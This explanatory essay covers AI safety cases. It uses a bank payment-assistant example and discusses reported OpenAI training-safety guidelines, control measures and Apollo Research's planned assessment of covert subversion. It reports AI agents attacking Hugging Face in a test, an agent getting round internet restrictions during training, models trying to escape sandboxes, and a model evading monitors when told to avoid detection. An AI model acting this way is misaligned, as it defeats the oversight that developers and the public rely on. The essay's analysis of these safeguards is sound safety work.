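The purpose of a safety case is to explain why anyone should trust the system, which test results don't do by themselves. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

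In the usual assurance case, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, a main claim rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on evidence such as a test, an inspection or a proof. The argument explains why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the main one. They think a strong case should also survive a deliberate search for doubts that would defeat it.

The bank's main claim might be that for the next six months, nobody can use the assistant to send new recipients more than €2,000 a day from one customer or €50,000 a day from all customers, even with complete control of the model. The bank would argue that the assistant can move money only through the payment software, that this software enforces both limits, and that the assistant can't change them.

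| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can move money only through the payment software | A review of its permissions, and a tester who used them to look for another way | A later feature, such as refunds, opens a second route |
| The software applies both limits to every payment | Inspection of the code, and trial payments just below and above each limit | Two payments arrive at the same instant, and the software checks both against the same remaining allowance |
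| The assistant can't change the limits or make a new recipient count as a known one | Attempts to do both with the assistant's permissions | One honest bill for €80 is enough to make the thief a known recipient |
| Staff discover a series of thefts within three days | Simulated thefts that the bank adds to the staff's ordinary work | The thief diverts real bills, and no customer complains for a month |

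The daily limits don't depend on the fourth claim, but the case would be much less reassuring without it. A thief who took €50,000 every day for six months would have about €9 million. If staff stop him within three days, he gets at most €150,000.

Once the doubts are written down, the bank can see what to examine next. The doubt about simultaneous payments is easy to test, and if the test reveals a flaw, Littlewood and Rushby's rule would require a new cap and a new assessment. The doubt about diverted bills is harder to test because it depends on what customers notice. The bank might have to change the claim to allow for a month of losses, up to €1.5 million, and then decide whether that is acceptable.

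The case would still hold if the language model were replaced, provided the new one got no new permissions, but only because the harm is a number that ordinary software can check. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards can't avoid using AI. A device that stops a self-driving car from hitting things has to recognise them first, and a filter for dangerous advice has to understand the advice. They suggest surrounding such guards with simpler or different ones, until the outermost rely only on conventional engineering. For language models in general use, they place more weight on recovering from failures, but point out that recovery doesn't work for irreversible harm.

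### Safety cases before training

OpenAI faces a version of this problem in which the harm can happen before it releases a model. Its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and another agent got round its internet restrictions during training in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

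According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence on how training shapes the model's behaviour, on the sandbox (the sealed-off computer environment that contains the model) and on live monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws in the training team's case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

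Several of these measures match what the payment assistant needs. In the dissent, someone with less at stake in the answer searches for defeating doubts. The automatic pause is a fixed limit, which works even if the person on call is asleep. The vetoes are probably less independent than their number suggests, since all the leaders work for the same company and read the same document. The guidelines also leave a large gap, because they cover only this stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't apply to a model's use inside the company or by the public.

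In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines as a good list to aspire to and thought that following them fully would be a great improvement. But he did not think they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusted listing risks one by one, because that method fails if the list is incomplete. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it.

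OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had moved from proposing safety cases to using them. It now judges at each stage whether its protections are sufficient together. During training it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model's good intentions. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet or escape the sandbox. This is close to the test in which the bank gives a thief the assistant's permissions, but OpenAI's version can find only the weaknesses that those models are able and willing to exploit.

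OpenAI also agreed on 16 November to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer, that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for it.
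- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. A record with no attempts is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected one, and OpenAI's own tests found that a model told to avoid detection could sometimes evade them. The second claim has the weakness of all clean trials, which is worse if a model can tell it is being tested. The first claim would help most if Apollo could establish it, because it would explain the clean record.

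Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees.

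InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the standards, so for now a developer could still decide for itself that a weak safety case was good enough.
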